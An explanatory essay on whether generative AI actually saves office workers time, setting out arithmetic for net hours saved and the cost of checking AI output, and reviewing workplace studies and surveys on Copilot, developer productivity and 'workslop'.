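# Does AI remove busy work or only move it? Automation, checking, and AI that reviews AI

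## What busy work is, and how to count an hour saved

Generative AI is software that produces text, program code or images in response to a request in ordinary language. It has made memos, funding applications, computer programs and much other office work easy to produce. Somebody still has to read the results, find the mistakes and decide whether to act. Whether AI shortens anyone's working day therefore depends less on how fast it writes than on who checks the output, how much more people write once writing is easy, and whether anybody needed the document in the first place.

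Merriam-Webster's *busywork* entry describes work that looks productive but only keeps a person occupied. A stricter definition is easier to apply. Busy work is work that takes time but could disappear without leaving a customer, a patient, a colleague in another department or anyone else outside the process worse off. People inside the process don't count because every form has someone who wants it, if only the clerk whose job is to file it.

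### Pointless work and dull work

People often use "busy work" for anything tedious, which confuses tedious but useful work with pointless work. In an interview with Weissman (2018), *The Rise of Bullshit Jobs*, the anthropologist David Graeber gave cleaning toilets as an example of a bad job that does some good. Toilets need cleaning, and the cleaner at least knows it. He called a job pointless if even the person doing it secretly believes it should not exist. Such a job may be very well paid and respected.

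Graeber's test relies on the worker's own opinion, and opinions about usefulness can be wrong. He describes how, when London Underground was closing its ticket offices, some people on the left thought the staff probably had pointless jobs, since a better society would make transport free. The striking staff answered with a list of what they did all day besides selling tickets, such as finding lost children and dealing with accidents and drunks. In that case onlookers misjudged the job, but with documents the writer often can't tell whether the work is useful, because the reader, if there is one, works in another building.

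The occupational psychologists Semmer, Tschan and colleagues (2019), in *Stress as Offense to Self*, use the term "unnecessary tasks" for tasks that should not exist. One of their examples is a report that people believe no one ever reads. Another is copying data by hand between two incompatible computer systems. Management could have avoided the copying by buying compatible systems, but with both installed, somebody may have to do it. By the definition above, that copying is not busy work, because some customer's order would go missing if it stopped. A questionnaire can separate needed work that has an avoidable cause from work that isn't needed at all. The one in *Do illegitimate tasks matter for registered nurses' work motivation?* has one item on whether tasks have to be done at all and another on whether they would exist if things were organised differently.

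Scholars of public administration have a matching idea for rules, which they call red tape. Pérez (2022), in *Red Tape Literature in Public Administration*, traces most empirical work on it to Barry Bozeman's 1993 definition: rules that remain in force and take effort to obey but do nothing for their purpose. The phrase "remain in force" is useful because a rule can serve a purpose at first and later stop serving it.

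The same is true of reports. Suppose two sales teams each spend four hours a month on a regional summary. In one company, a manager reads it to decide how to move stock between warehouses. In the other, the manager who asked for it left two years ago, and the summary goes into a shared folder that nobody opens. The two summaries could be identical and equally boring to write, but only the second is busy work, because it can't change anyone's decision.

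The test is harder to apply in two kinds of case. A maintenance log may go unread for ten years and then be the only thing that explains an accident, so a log that nobody read this year isn't necessarily busy work. Other work is necessary only because competitors do it, and Graeber puts telemarketers and corporate lawyers in this group. Whether such work counts as busy work depends on how many firms stop doing it, because a single firm that stops loses something, while if every firm stopped at once, perhaps no one else would notice.

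### Making a thing and judging it

Producing a piece of work and evaluating whether it is good enough to use are separate jobs, even when one person does both. Someone who writes a report by hand does much of the evaluating along the way, because they may notice that a figure looks odd as they type it. Generative AI separates the two jobs. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) describes a shift in the user's role from production to evaluation. The paper calls this shift relative, since writing a good prompt is still a form of production. It also describes new work that comes with the tool, which includes prompting the system and then adapting its output.

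One economic framework treats production as a set of tasks, each done by either a person or a machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use it to separate two effects of technology on workers. In displacement, automation moves existing tasks from people to machines. In reinstatement, technology creates new tasks for people, which in their model always raises the demand for labour. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) gives AI systems that answer customer enquiries as an example of displacement, and the work of data scientists and drone pilots as examples of reinstatement.

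Checking what an AI wrote is a new task for people. Economists who study wages usually see new tasks as good news, but a worker who hoped to go home earlier has to subtract the time spent checking from the time saved. Both views of the same hour can be right.

Jobs are bundles of such tasks, and AI seldom affects every task in the bundle. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) point out in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that labour markets price jobs, not tasks. When a task is easy to separate from the job (a weak bundle), AI can take it over and the job narrows. When it is not (a strong bundle), AI improves the work inside the job and the person stays. Strong bundles matter more for counting hours, because the time AI frees remains in the same person's day, where something else can fill it.

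AI can also change how work is divided into tasks. In the model of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the smallest unit of work is a step, and a firm can let AI run several steps in a row, so that a person deals only with the end of the chain. In one illustration, seven steps become five tasks: three that people do by hand, one step that AI performs, and one chain of three AI steps. Chaining saves human time, but errors compound along the chain. The expected human time for a chain is the time its last step requires, divided by the product of the success rates of all its steps. If AI gets each of three steps right nine times in ten, the whole chain succeeds about 73 per cent of the time, so the person should expect to spend about 1.4 times as long on it as on a flawless chain.

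### The accounting

All of this fits into one line of arithmetic:

**net hours saved = old hours − prompting, checking and fixing − hours pushed onto others − hours spent on extra output**

"Old hours" are the time the task took before AI. The person using the tool does the prompting, checking and fixing. Hours pushed onto others are the extra time colleagues spend because work reaches them in a worse state than it used to, such as working out what a paragraph means or redoing a table. Extra output is work people produce only because it now takes little effort.

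Workers who check AI output less save their own time but pass more errors on to others. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who hands a task to AI and chooses how carefully to check the result. Each further bit of checking takes more effort than the last, because obvious errors show up quickly while deep ones need independent recalculation or an expert. When the worker finds an error, they redo the task by hand. Suppose redoing a report takes four hours and AI gets one report in four wrong. A check that catches every failure adds an average of one hour of redoing per report. A skim that catches half of them adds only half an hour, but one report in eight goes out wrong. The worker's timesheet shows the time saved by skimming but not the time lost by whoever acts on a wrong report.

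Faster tools were producing extra output long before AI. Harford (2026), in *What if AI just makes us work harder?*, recalls that email is far quicker than a letter but brought many low-value messages, and that the photocopier let students copy articles quickly but did not help them read any faster.

Suppose a report used to take 4 hours. With AI, prompting takes half an hour, checking and fixing take an hour, and colleagues spend an hour more on it than they would have on the old version. Then, because reports have become so easy to produce, someone asks for a second one, which takes everyone just as long.

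| | One report | A second report as well |
|---|---|---|
| Old hours | 4 | 4 |
| Prompting, checking and fixing | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Hours pushed onto others | −1 | −1 |
| Hours spent on extra output | 0 | −2.5 |
| **Net hours saved** | **1.5** | **−1** |

The organisation saves an hour and a half with one report, but with two it spends an hour more than it did before AI. The writer's own time has still gone from 4 hours to 3, so they can truthfully say that AI saved them an hour, even though their colleagues have lost two.

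A balance of −1 is a loss only if the second report is not worth the time it takes. Let *v* be the largest number of hours the organisation would sensibly spend to get that report. The overall gain is 1.5 hours from the first report plus *v* − 2.5 from the second, or *v* − 1. If the second report is busy work, *v* is zero and the organisation has lost an hour. If *v* is 2, the organisation is better off than before AI, but it would have gained more by stopping at one report. If *v* is above 2.5, the second report is worth the time it takes, and the balance is negative because people chose to spend more time on something useful.

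METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, worked out a general form of this problem. In its example, a software engineer works an eight-hour day and writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program, which a colleague reviews before they go in), each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer now writes eight of them alongside the same four documents. The old day's work would take 6 hours instead of 8, a speed-up of 33 per cent. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a speed-up of 50 per cent. The gain in value lies somewhere between the two. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, the gain is about 41 per cent. Yet the net hours saved are zero, because the two freed hours went into four more pull requests. Since the gain can be large even when no hours are saved, a count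 of hours needs to be accompanied by a judgement of what the work is worth.

The gap between the measures widens as AI gets faster. When METR supposes that the time for a pull request falls from five hours to one, the same calculation gives 67 per cent for the old work, 200 per cent for the new, and 124 per cent for value. In the companion note *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) call the extreme case a "Cadillac task", meaning something a person would never have done when it took longer but now does often because it is quick. One of them began building personal apps once an AI model could produce a working one in a single attempt. This cut the work from months to minutes, but they judge the gain in value to be modest because he had built almost none before. That alone shows only that an app was not worth months of his time. Their stronger evidence is that he still built almost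 none after earlier AI tools had considerably reduced the work.

For the two reports, the same reasoning gives a gain of between 1.5 hours (the saving on the old work) and 3 hours (two reports would have taken 8 hours by hand and now take 5). But it assumes that people divide their own time sensibly and know how long each task takes, which is often not true in an office. The manager who asks for a second report may do none of the 2.5 hours of work, and so has little reason to ask whether the report is worth that time. As a result, *v* can fall to zero and the balance can become negative.

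The calculation also compares AI with the old way of doing the task, which overstates AI's benefit when the task is busy work. If nobody uses the 4-hour report, using AI saves an hour and a half, but dropping the report saves all four hours.

Two questions remain that can't be settled by arithmetic. The first is where the hours that AI appears to save go, whether into other tasks, checking, more output or extra work for colleagues. The second is what changes when AI also does the evaluating. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that a machine must produce something cheaply and a human must also be able to verify it at a reasonable cost. If a second AI does the checking, the hour of checking in the example shrinks towards zero, and the saving on a single report rises from 1.5 hours to as much as 2.5. That figure holds only if the second AI catches what the person would have caught.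 Otherwise, a colleague spends some of that hour dealing with what it missed, or the mistake goes uncorrected.

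## What people do with the time AI saves

The best measurement of AI's effect on ordinary office work concerns email. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analyses an experiment that Microsoft ran with 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. The firms recruited 7,137 workers, and half of them, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside the email, document and video-meeting programs they already used. For six months the researchers measured the workers' time using the programs' time stamps, which record when somebody had an email open but not what it contained.

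Three of the four authors work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. Random assignment protects the comparison fairly well against bias, and most of what the team measured did not change, so the results do little to promote the product.

### Less email, the same meetings

| Per worker, per week | Before | Effect of a licence | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours |
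| Email outside working hours | 2.2 hours | −0.3 hours | −0.8 hours |
| Email-free blocks of half an hour or more | 26.2 hours | +1.4 hours | +4.0 hours |
| Video meetings | 5.2 hours | no clear change | no clear change |
| Time in Word (Word users only) | 1.6 hours | no clear change | no clear change |
| Documents finished (Word users only) | 0.76 | no clear change | no clear change |

The effects of a licence and of regular use differ because many people with a licence hardly used Copilot, and one in ten never opened it. The saving of 1.3 hours is an average over everybody with a licence. The 3.6 hours, a cut of 31 per cent, is an estimate for people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because their firm gave them access. The researchers in effect divide the average saving by the extra share of regular users that the licences created, about 36 per cent.

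That division credits the whole saving to regular users. Someone who opened Copilot every third week presumably saved a little time too, which would make 3.6 hours too high. In the abstract of the November 2025 revision, Dillon and colleagues report a smaller saving of two hours a week in the second half of the experiment, for the 80 per cent of licence holders who used the tool. An earlier paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), looked only at time spent reading email, among some 6,000 of the workers, and found a saving of half an hour a week. An employer should probably expect a licence to save one to two hours a week.

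Copilot users spent less time on email but replied to about as many conversations each week, and about as quickly. Nobody looked at the text of the replies, so it is unknown whether they got worse and caused problems for recipients.

It is also unclear from the logs how people used the time they saved on email. The researchers call the longer email-free blocks "concentration time", but they count any half hour of the working day with no email activity, and less email produces more of those almost automatically. People did not spend noticeably more time in Word or finish noticeably more documents.

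People used Copilot more in Teams, Microsoft's video-meeting program, than anywhere else, and it could summarize what everyone had said, but they still spent as long in meetings as before. One possible explanation that Dillon and colleagues consider is that AI note-taking made meetings more useful for getting work done, so people may have done more in them and used up the time saved. In that case the mix of meetings should have changed, but it hardly did.

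The researchers lean towards coordination as the explanation. A worker can change how she handles her own email without asking anybody, but a weekly meeting of eight people gets shorter only if the eight agree. In this experiment, the median worker had only one close colleague with the same tool. The only meeting habit that changed, very slightly, was joining late or leaving early, which a person can do alone.

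This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. When the researchers split the sample by how many close colleagues had Copilot, meeting time didn't fall in either half. Even in the half with more Copilot users, only 37 per cent of close colleagues had the tool on average, which may have been too few to make a difference. Or people may hold meetings for reasons that a good summary doesn't address. An experiment that gave the tool to whole departments could distinguish between these possibilities.

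Licence holders used Copilot in 75 per cent of weeks at the firm with the highest use and in 6 per cent at the firm with the lowest. The firm someone worked for predicted their use better than how they had worked before.

All of these findings come from the first year of one product, when the tools were much weaker than today's and a team usually had one or two licences. Later studies of office work cover more people and more recent tools, but they did not use a random draw.

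### Other tasks, or a breather

One way to find the missing hours is to ask people about them. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. All of them worked in eleven occupations where chatbots ought to matter most, among them accountants, teachers, office clerks and software developers. Of the chatbot users, 85 per cent put saved time into other job tasks. About 30 per cent spent more time on the same task that had just become quicker, and fewer than 10 per cent took more breaks or leisure. (The shares overlap, since one person can do several of these.)

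Some of the other tasks were new. Eight per cent of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots where the employer had done nothing about them. The share was about 17 or 18 per cent where the employer encouraged chatbots, bought them or trained people to use them. Roughly 42 per cent of the new AI-related work was producing things with AI, 35 per cent was checking its output for quality or compliance, and 26 per cent was fitting the tools into the workplace.

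AI also created work for people who did not use it. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10 per cent reported extra work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it.

Unusually, Humlum and Vestergaard could check the answers in their Danish study against official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users earned 4 to 9 per cent more than similar non-users, but they had already done so before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The researchers therefore compared how each group's pay and hours changed after that date. By December 2024 they found no difference between those changes, with enough precision to rule out an average effect above 2 per cent in either direction. On a 37-hour week, 2 per cent is about 45 minutes.

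Pay also did not change for daily users, or for people who said that chatbots saved them more than an hour a day, which is over 13 per cent of a 37-hour week. If those people were right, they either did other work for their employers in that time or kept it as slack.

Such records cannot show how hard people worked within an hour, or whether they sent prompts from home in their free time. Comparing users with non-users also misses anything that changed for both groups at once, although Humlum and Vestergaard argue from several directions that such effects were small. Chatbot users moved into new occupations a little more often than non-users. Those who moved saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers' did, but they were too few to shift the average.

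Suh and Oh (2026), economists at the Bank of Korea, conclude in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* that workers took the time AI saved mainly as on-the-job leisure, meaning a slower pace or longer breaks. In May and June 2025 they asked 5,512 workers in Korea how AI had changed the hours each task took and, separately, the amount of work done. People who had used generative AI in the past week cut their working time by 3.8 per cent on average, about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week, though roughly half of them saved close to nothing. Those who saved more time did not tend to produce more, with a correlation of 0.008 between time saved and change in output.

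The paper's numbers support a weaker claim. Active time fell by 3.8 per cent. If people had spent all of that time on breaks, the share of the day spent on breaks would have risen by at least three percentage points, unless they were already idle for more than a fifth of the day. It rose by 1.3 points, so some of the time must have gone elsewhere, perhaps into leaving earlier.

Even so, the gap with Denmark is large. Differences in method may explain part of it. In the Danish survey, people reported what they did with the time, and employees don't readily say that they took a break. Suh and Oh inferred the slack from hours and output. The Korean sample also covers every kind of job, including many in which workers with a fixed quota have nothing to do with a spare half hour.

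### A fuller day

AI reduced employees' breaks, among other things, at a 200-person technology company in the United States that gave its staff broad access to generative AI. Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying the company. She described the research, which she did with Aruna Ranganathan, in an interview with Counts for the university's business school.

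People at the company took on work that someone else used to do or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening because starting a task now took so little effort. They also worked on several tasks at once, leaving AI running while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting, and some ran several AI agents together. They often did these things without being asked.

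People described a sense of momentum while they were prompting and experimenting, but when they looked back over their work as a whole, some said they felt busier and less able to switch off. Ye worries that managers will come to treat the extra effort as normal and expect more after each gain. That prediction is reasonable, but eight months is a short time to test it.

A single company can show that this happens, and how. Ye was on site regularly and held more than 40 interviews, so she could learn about things payroll records miss, such as prompts sent during lunch. But she had no similar company without AI for comparison, and one would expect to find this behaviour at a technology firm full of willing experimenters. Her account gives no figure for the extra hours, and the research is still in progress. Still, it could explain why the Danish records are flat even though people feel that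 work has changed, because a salaried employee who works through lunch probably has the same recorded hours as before.

There are also data from employers, though they come from a company that sells monitoring software. ActivTrak's *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026) summarises three years of computer activity, up to the end of 2025, from 163,638 employees whose employers use its software. Over that period the average workday shrank by 2 per cent, from 8 hours 53 minutes to 8 hours 44. Time spent collaborating rose by 34 per cent, to 52 minutes a day, and the average stretch of focused work fell from about 14 minutes to 13.

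ActivTrak's most dramatic numbers come from comparing the activity of 10,584 people for 180 days before and after they took up AI. Their time in email rose by 104 per cent and in chat by 145 per cent, and their time in every other category of work that ActivTrak measured rose by at least 27 per cent. These increases are hard to believe as effects of AI, because people would have needed a much longer day to fit them in, and the workday across the whole dataset got shorter. More likely, many of them took up AI just as their jobs became busier, or just as more of their work moved onto the computer. The before-and-after comparison can't separate these changes from the effect of the tool.

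On email, the Microsoft experiment deserves more trust than ActivTrak's study because it randomly assigned who got the assistant. Both findings could be true if each person handles messages faster while everyone sends more, but ActivTrak's design can't establish that.

ActivTrak's figure for focus is more reliable because it comes with a comparison group. AI users lost 23 minutes of focused time a day, about 9 per cent, while non-users lost almost none. This fits what Ye saw, but the company's other figures fit less well. The share of employees ActivTrak classes as overworked fell from 12 to 7 per cent, and the share it rates as at risk of burnout fell by about a fifth, to 5 per cent. These records show no general rise in exhaustion, at least as far as software can detect it.

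### Savings people feel and savings on a clock

Much of the evidence on time saved comes from people's own estimates. The *M365 Copilot Experiment Findings Report* (2025) describes a trial across the UK government in which participants estimated that Copilot saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. That is a little over two hours a week, close to the saving on email alone in the logs from Microsoft's experiment, so the estimate seems plausible. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* covers a trial at a single government department, where staff estimated that the tool saved 1.3 hours on a drafting task and 72 per cent were satisfied with it, but the evaluators found no evidence that productivity had risen.

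In one trial, experienced programmers believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the trial, which they ran for METR with 16 developers and 246 real tasks, on projects the developers had worked on for an average of five years. They randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

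Both before and after doing the work, the developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, which is a reason to be careful with surveys. The slowdown was measured in 16 experts working on code they knew very well, with tools from the spring of 2025.

METR started a second trial that August with newer tools and more people. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, but they distrust them. Ten developers from the first trial now finished tasks 18 per cent faster with AI, with a margin of error from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. The 47 new recruits were 4 per cent faster with AI, and the margin of error again included no change.

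The measured gain is in doubt because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did join told METR that they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The trial also paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first, which probably discouraged some developers too. The missing work is the kind AI helps with most, so METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than the measured one.

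Some developers also found it hard to report how long a task had taken, because they had set an agent to work on it and turned to something unrelated while it ran. Ye observed the same habit of running several things at once, and it makes an "hour saved" hard even to define. If a developer supervises three agents for an hour and all three finish, each task took between twenty minutes and an hour of her time, depending on how she counts.

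METR has since tried giving everybody the same job, so that nobody can hold back the tasks that suit AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, gave participants eight hours of active human time to speed up a program for further training an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot had no group working without AI, but a gain of that size from one model to a later one makes the slowdown of early 2025 a poor guide to what programmers experience now.

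People's sense of how much AI speeds them up has also grown, and it probably still exceeds the actual speedup. In an earlier METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, conducted from February to April, the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. METR had expected this gap, because Cadillac tasks raise speed more than value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public output from two of them and judged that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may be better calibrated, or their own research may have biased them toward low estimates.

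Some programmers now report smaller time savings from AI. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers an annual survey by the software company Atlassian, in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68 to 26 per cent in a year. The drop is surprising because the tools got much better over that year. One possibility is that people no longer remember how long the work took by hand and now compare today's AI with last year's. Another is that correcting AI output takes up more of the week than it did. Engineering leaders in the survey reported spending a larger share of their time on this than developers did.

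### Which tasks shrank

Suh and Oh's survey gives the most detailed account of where AI saves time. Of 156 tasks with enough respondents, 140 got shorter, but by only 1.9 per cent on average across all of them. Problem-solving and data analysis shrank most, by 11.8 per cent, followed closely by preparing teaching materials. Ten tasks got longer, mainly physical coordination and dealing with customer complaints. For a typical user, one task accounted for about 70 per cent of the time saved, and much of the rest of the week changed little.

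Most of the tasks that shrank, such as email, are ones a person can do alone at a screen. Shared documents may fit this pattern too. In Microsoft's experiment, regular Copilot users finished documents they had written with colleagues about three days sooner, a quarter faster than before, while documents they wrote alone showed no clear change. But the researchers measured the time from creating a document to finishing it, which is mostly time spent waiting for somebody, so a document can be finished sooner without anyone having worked less on it. Dillon and colleagues suggest that AI helped people keep up with each other's edits, which each of them can do alone.

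Software shows how making one of these solitary tasks much quicker affects the next person in line. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used work records through March 2026 from about 700 firms to compare early adopters of AI with firms that adopted it late or not at all. After firms brought in AI agents, their engineers produced 30 per cent more lines of code and 23 per cent more pull requests. The number of finished pieces of software work did not clearly rise, and Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent. They found no sign that each piece had become bigger.

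The extra code created a backlog for reviewers. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision. Work had shifted from writing code to reading other people's code.

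## The cost of checking AI output, and who pays it

The reviewers at those software firms bore the cost of checking, which is the time and expertise needed to establish whether a piece of work is right. The same cost arises whenever one person gives one task to AI. She can calculate how long she can spend checking before it would have been quicker to do the task herself.

### The break-even rule

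Call the time the task takes by hand *h*, the time to write the prompt *g* and the time to check the result *v*. Let *p* be the chance that the AI's work is good enough to use. Suppose for now that her check catches every failure and that she redoes each failed task by hand. With AI, the task then takes her, on average,

g + v + (1 − p) × h

She comes out ahead if that is less than *h*, which simplifies to:

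**use AI if g + v < p × h**

Suppose a report takes 60 minutes to write by hand, prompting an AI to write it takes 5 minutes, and the AI gets it right seven times in ten. If the worker rewrites the failed reports by hand, the AI saves her an average of 42 minutes of writing per report. Subtracting the 5 minutes of prompting leaves 37 minutes for checking. If checking takes 40 minutes, she is slower on average than if she wrote every report by hand, even though the AI gets most of them right.

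The rule stays the same if she answers each failure with a new prompt, because she then needs 1/*p* attempts on average, each taking *g* + *v*. This assumes later attempts are as likely to work as the first, which is doubtful if the AI lacked a fact it needed. Often she can repair a bad draft instead of starting again. If a repair takes 20 minutes, using the AI saves her time as long as checking takes less than 49 minutes.

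Real checks miss things, though, and a missed failure costs time later. Let *c* be the share of failures that a check catches, and *L* the time that each missed one costs everybody. The average total becomes

g + v + (1 − p) × [c × h + (1 − c) × L]

The table applies this to the same report. It assumes that a 15-minute check catches two failures in three, and that colleagues lose four hours whenever a bad report gets through. It also assumes that reports written by hand are always right, which makes the old way of working look better than it is.

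| Average minutes per report | Sender | Colleagues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| AI, with a 15-minute check | 32 | 24 | 56 |
| AI, unchecked | 5 | 72 | 77 |

The organisation gains slightly if the sender checks the report and loses if she doesn't, but she is by far best off not checking. Even a sender who isn't lazy and bears some of the consequences may prefer not to know about errors, because she has to spend an hour redoing the report for each one she finds. Finding an error leaves her worse off than missing it unless she expects to bear more than a quarter of the four-hour loss that a missed error causes.

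### Why checking is slow and hard to finish

The formula treats *v* as a number the worker knows in advance. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), republished by the Kansas Press Association, the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh explains why workers usually don't know it. People who make something can generally tell when it is done, or at least good enough. A checker doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what form it would take, so it isn't obvious when to stop.

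In principle, the example implies a point at which to stop checking. Three reports in ten contain a failure, and catching one saves three hours, because it replaces a four-hour loss with an hour of redoing the work. Catching every failure instead of none is therefore worth an average of 54 minutes per report, so an extra minute of checking is worthwhile only if it raises the catch rate by about two percentage points or more. But this calculation requires *p*, *c* and *L*, and someone checking a draft at the end of the workday knows none of them.

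Fluent writing makes AI output harder to check. Feigh cites research showing that people are more likely to believe material that is easy to read. She also cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies in which people remembered what they had produced themselves far better than what they had only read. Someone who wrote a report by hand knows which figures she was unsure about. When AI writes it, the doubtful and solid figures appear in the same confident tone, and she has to work out which is which.

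A checker who finds a mistake must also correct it and then check the correction. According to Feigh, people are less likely to fix a mistake they have found if fixing it takes a lot of work, so the checker in the example would be less likely to fix one that takes an hour to redo.

Checking also becomes less worthwhile as AI improves. If the AI gets the report right 95 times in 100, the 15-minute check in the table saves time only if a missed failure would waste more than eight and a half hours. Skipping the check would then make sense for most office documents. Feigh compares the remaining danger to airport security, where screeners miss rare threats more often than common ones because they come to assume the rare ones aren't there. A worker who has passed forty good drafts in a row will probably pass the next one the same way, even if it is a contract.

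*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) counts the time, concentration and organising that checking requires as labour, which it calls the "verification burden". It describes this burden as acute in healthcare and lighter in software, where automated tests do part of the checking. Feigh, who uses the same term, doesn't think the research establishes a universal "tax" on AI work. The break-even rule leads to the same conclusion, since the burden depends on *v*, which may be ten seconds for a spreadsheet with a known total.

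### What workers say it costs them

The most detailed figures come from the Work AI Index, a survey of 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. An institute that includes academics from Stanford and Berkeley ran the survey between December 2025 and January 2026. The institute's sponsor is Glean, which sells AI search and agents to companies. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) reports that saving alongside 6.4 hours a week of "botsitting", the time people spend giving AI tools context, supervising them and repairing their output.

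Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* breaks down the 6.4 hours. Supplying context, which counts as prompting in the break-even rule, takes 2.3 hours. Supervising the output takes 2.2 hours and debugging it takes 1.7. Workers also reported that 36 per cent of their AI sessions needed substantial rework or a complete restart. That makes *p* about 0.64 and leaves 33 minutes for checking the one-hour report.

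Subtracting 6.4 from 11 gives a net saving of 4.6 hours only if people left botsitting out when they estimated their savings, and some of them presumably included it. The eleven hours also look odd. Workers in the survey said that AI automates 27 per cent of their output, and 27 per cent of a 40-hour week is 10.8 hours. If that is how the number came about, it measures how much work people hand to AI rather than how much time they get back. In any case, eleven hours is several times larger than any saving researchers have found in logs or payroll records.

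Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, commissioned a similar survey in November 2025. Its 3,200 respondents all used AI and worked full-time at organisations with at least $100 million in annual revenue. Workday's *Companies Are Leaving AI Gains on the Table* (2026) reports that rework uses up nearly 40 per cent of the time AI saves. ACS, the Australian professional body for computing, misreported this as a much larger loss, with employees spending nearly 40 per cent of all their time checking AI output and fixing its mistakes.

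Workday's *Measuring the Real Value of AI* puts the share of saved time lost to rework at 37 per cent, and the rework itself at a week and a half per employee per year. That is about 60 hours, so the total saving must be about 160 hours a year, or a little over three hours a week. This fits the one to seven hours a week that most respondents reported saving. The share cannot be of all working time, because 40 per cent of that would be sixteen hours a week, more than twice the largest saving in that range. After rework, roughly two hours a week remain, which is close to what Microsoft's experiment found for email.

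Both sponsors sell workplace AI, so they have an interest in finding large savings, and in finding that some of those savings are lost to a problem their own products can fix. Glean blames tools that lack context about the user's company, and it sells tools that supply that context. Workday blames "one-size-fits-all" tools and contrasts them with its own. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to trust the survey answers more than the companies' explanations.

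Both surveys also rely on people's estimates of their own time, and the programmers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged even whether AI had made them faster or slower. People already revised first drafts before AI, but neither survey followed a similar group that worked without it, so the surveys don't show how much of the rework is new.

### When the sender doesn't check

Many people use AI output without checking it, at least sometimes. Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* that 66 per cent of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. That figure includes people who have done so only once, perhaps for something as harmless as a meeting invitation. Glean's survey, which covers cases more likely to cause harm, found that 41 per cent of workers sometimes deliver AI work they couldn't explain if asked, and that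 12 per cent knowingly send out work they believe is wrong.

Someone else then has to do the checking. The Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* retells an example from the Work AI Index about a junior engineer called Robin, who pasted in thousands of lines of AI-generated code before going to bed. Part of the code was broken, and a senior engineer who was already late for a deadline had to untangle it while Robin struggled to explain what it did. Robin would presumably still report that the AI saved a lot of time that week.

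Researchers at BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab call this kind of output workslop, meaning AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. In August and September 2025 they surveyed 1,150 American desk workers, describing workslop without using the word. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports that 40 per cent had received some in the past month and that each case took about two hours to sort out. BetterUp estimates the cost at $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000.

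The two cost estimates are consistent only if the $186 applies just to the people who received workslop. For all 10,000 employees, it would total more than $22 million a year, and 40 per cent of that is about $9 million.

Alex Liebscher, a BetterUp scientist, told Jacobs, a journalist writing for an accountancy magazine, that the two hours were about 20 minutes more than people would have spent if the sender had not used AI. So by their own estimate, recipients would have spent more than an hour and a half on that colleague's work anyway. If BetterUp priced the full two hours, as it seems to have done, AI accounts for about a sixth of the $9 million, or some $1.5 million.

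Even the 20-minute figure is a guess about a hypothetical, and recipients who were already annoyed may have guessed high. The survey also covered only AI work that disappointed people, so it leaves out the memos that AI made clearer and quicker to read. Those benefits would have to be weighed against the time lost.

Two hours per case is also less than the four in the table. At two hours, the unchecked report takes the sender and her colleague an average of 41 minutes between them, which is less than writing it by hand would take. A company could tolerate quite a lot of workslop at that rate. But if the report goes to three colleagues and each loses two hours to every bad one, the average total rises to 113 minutes.

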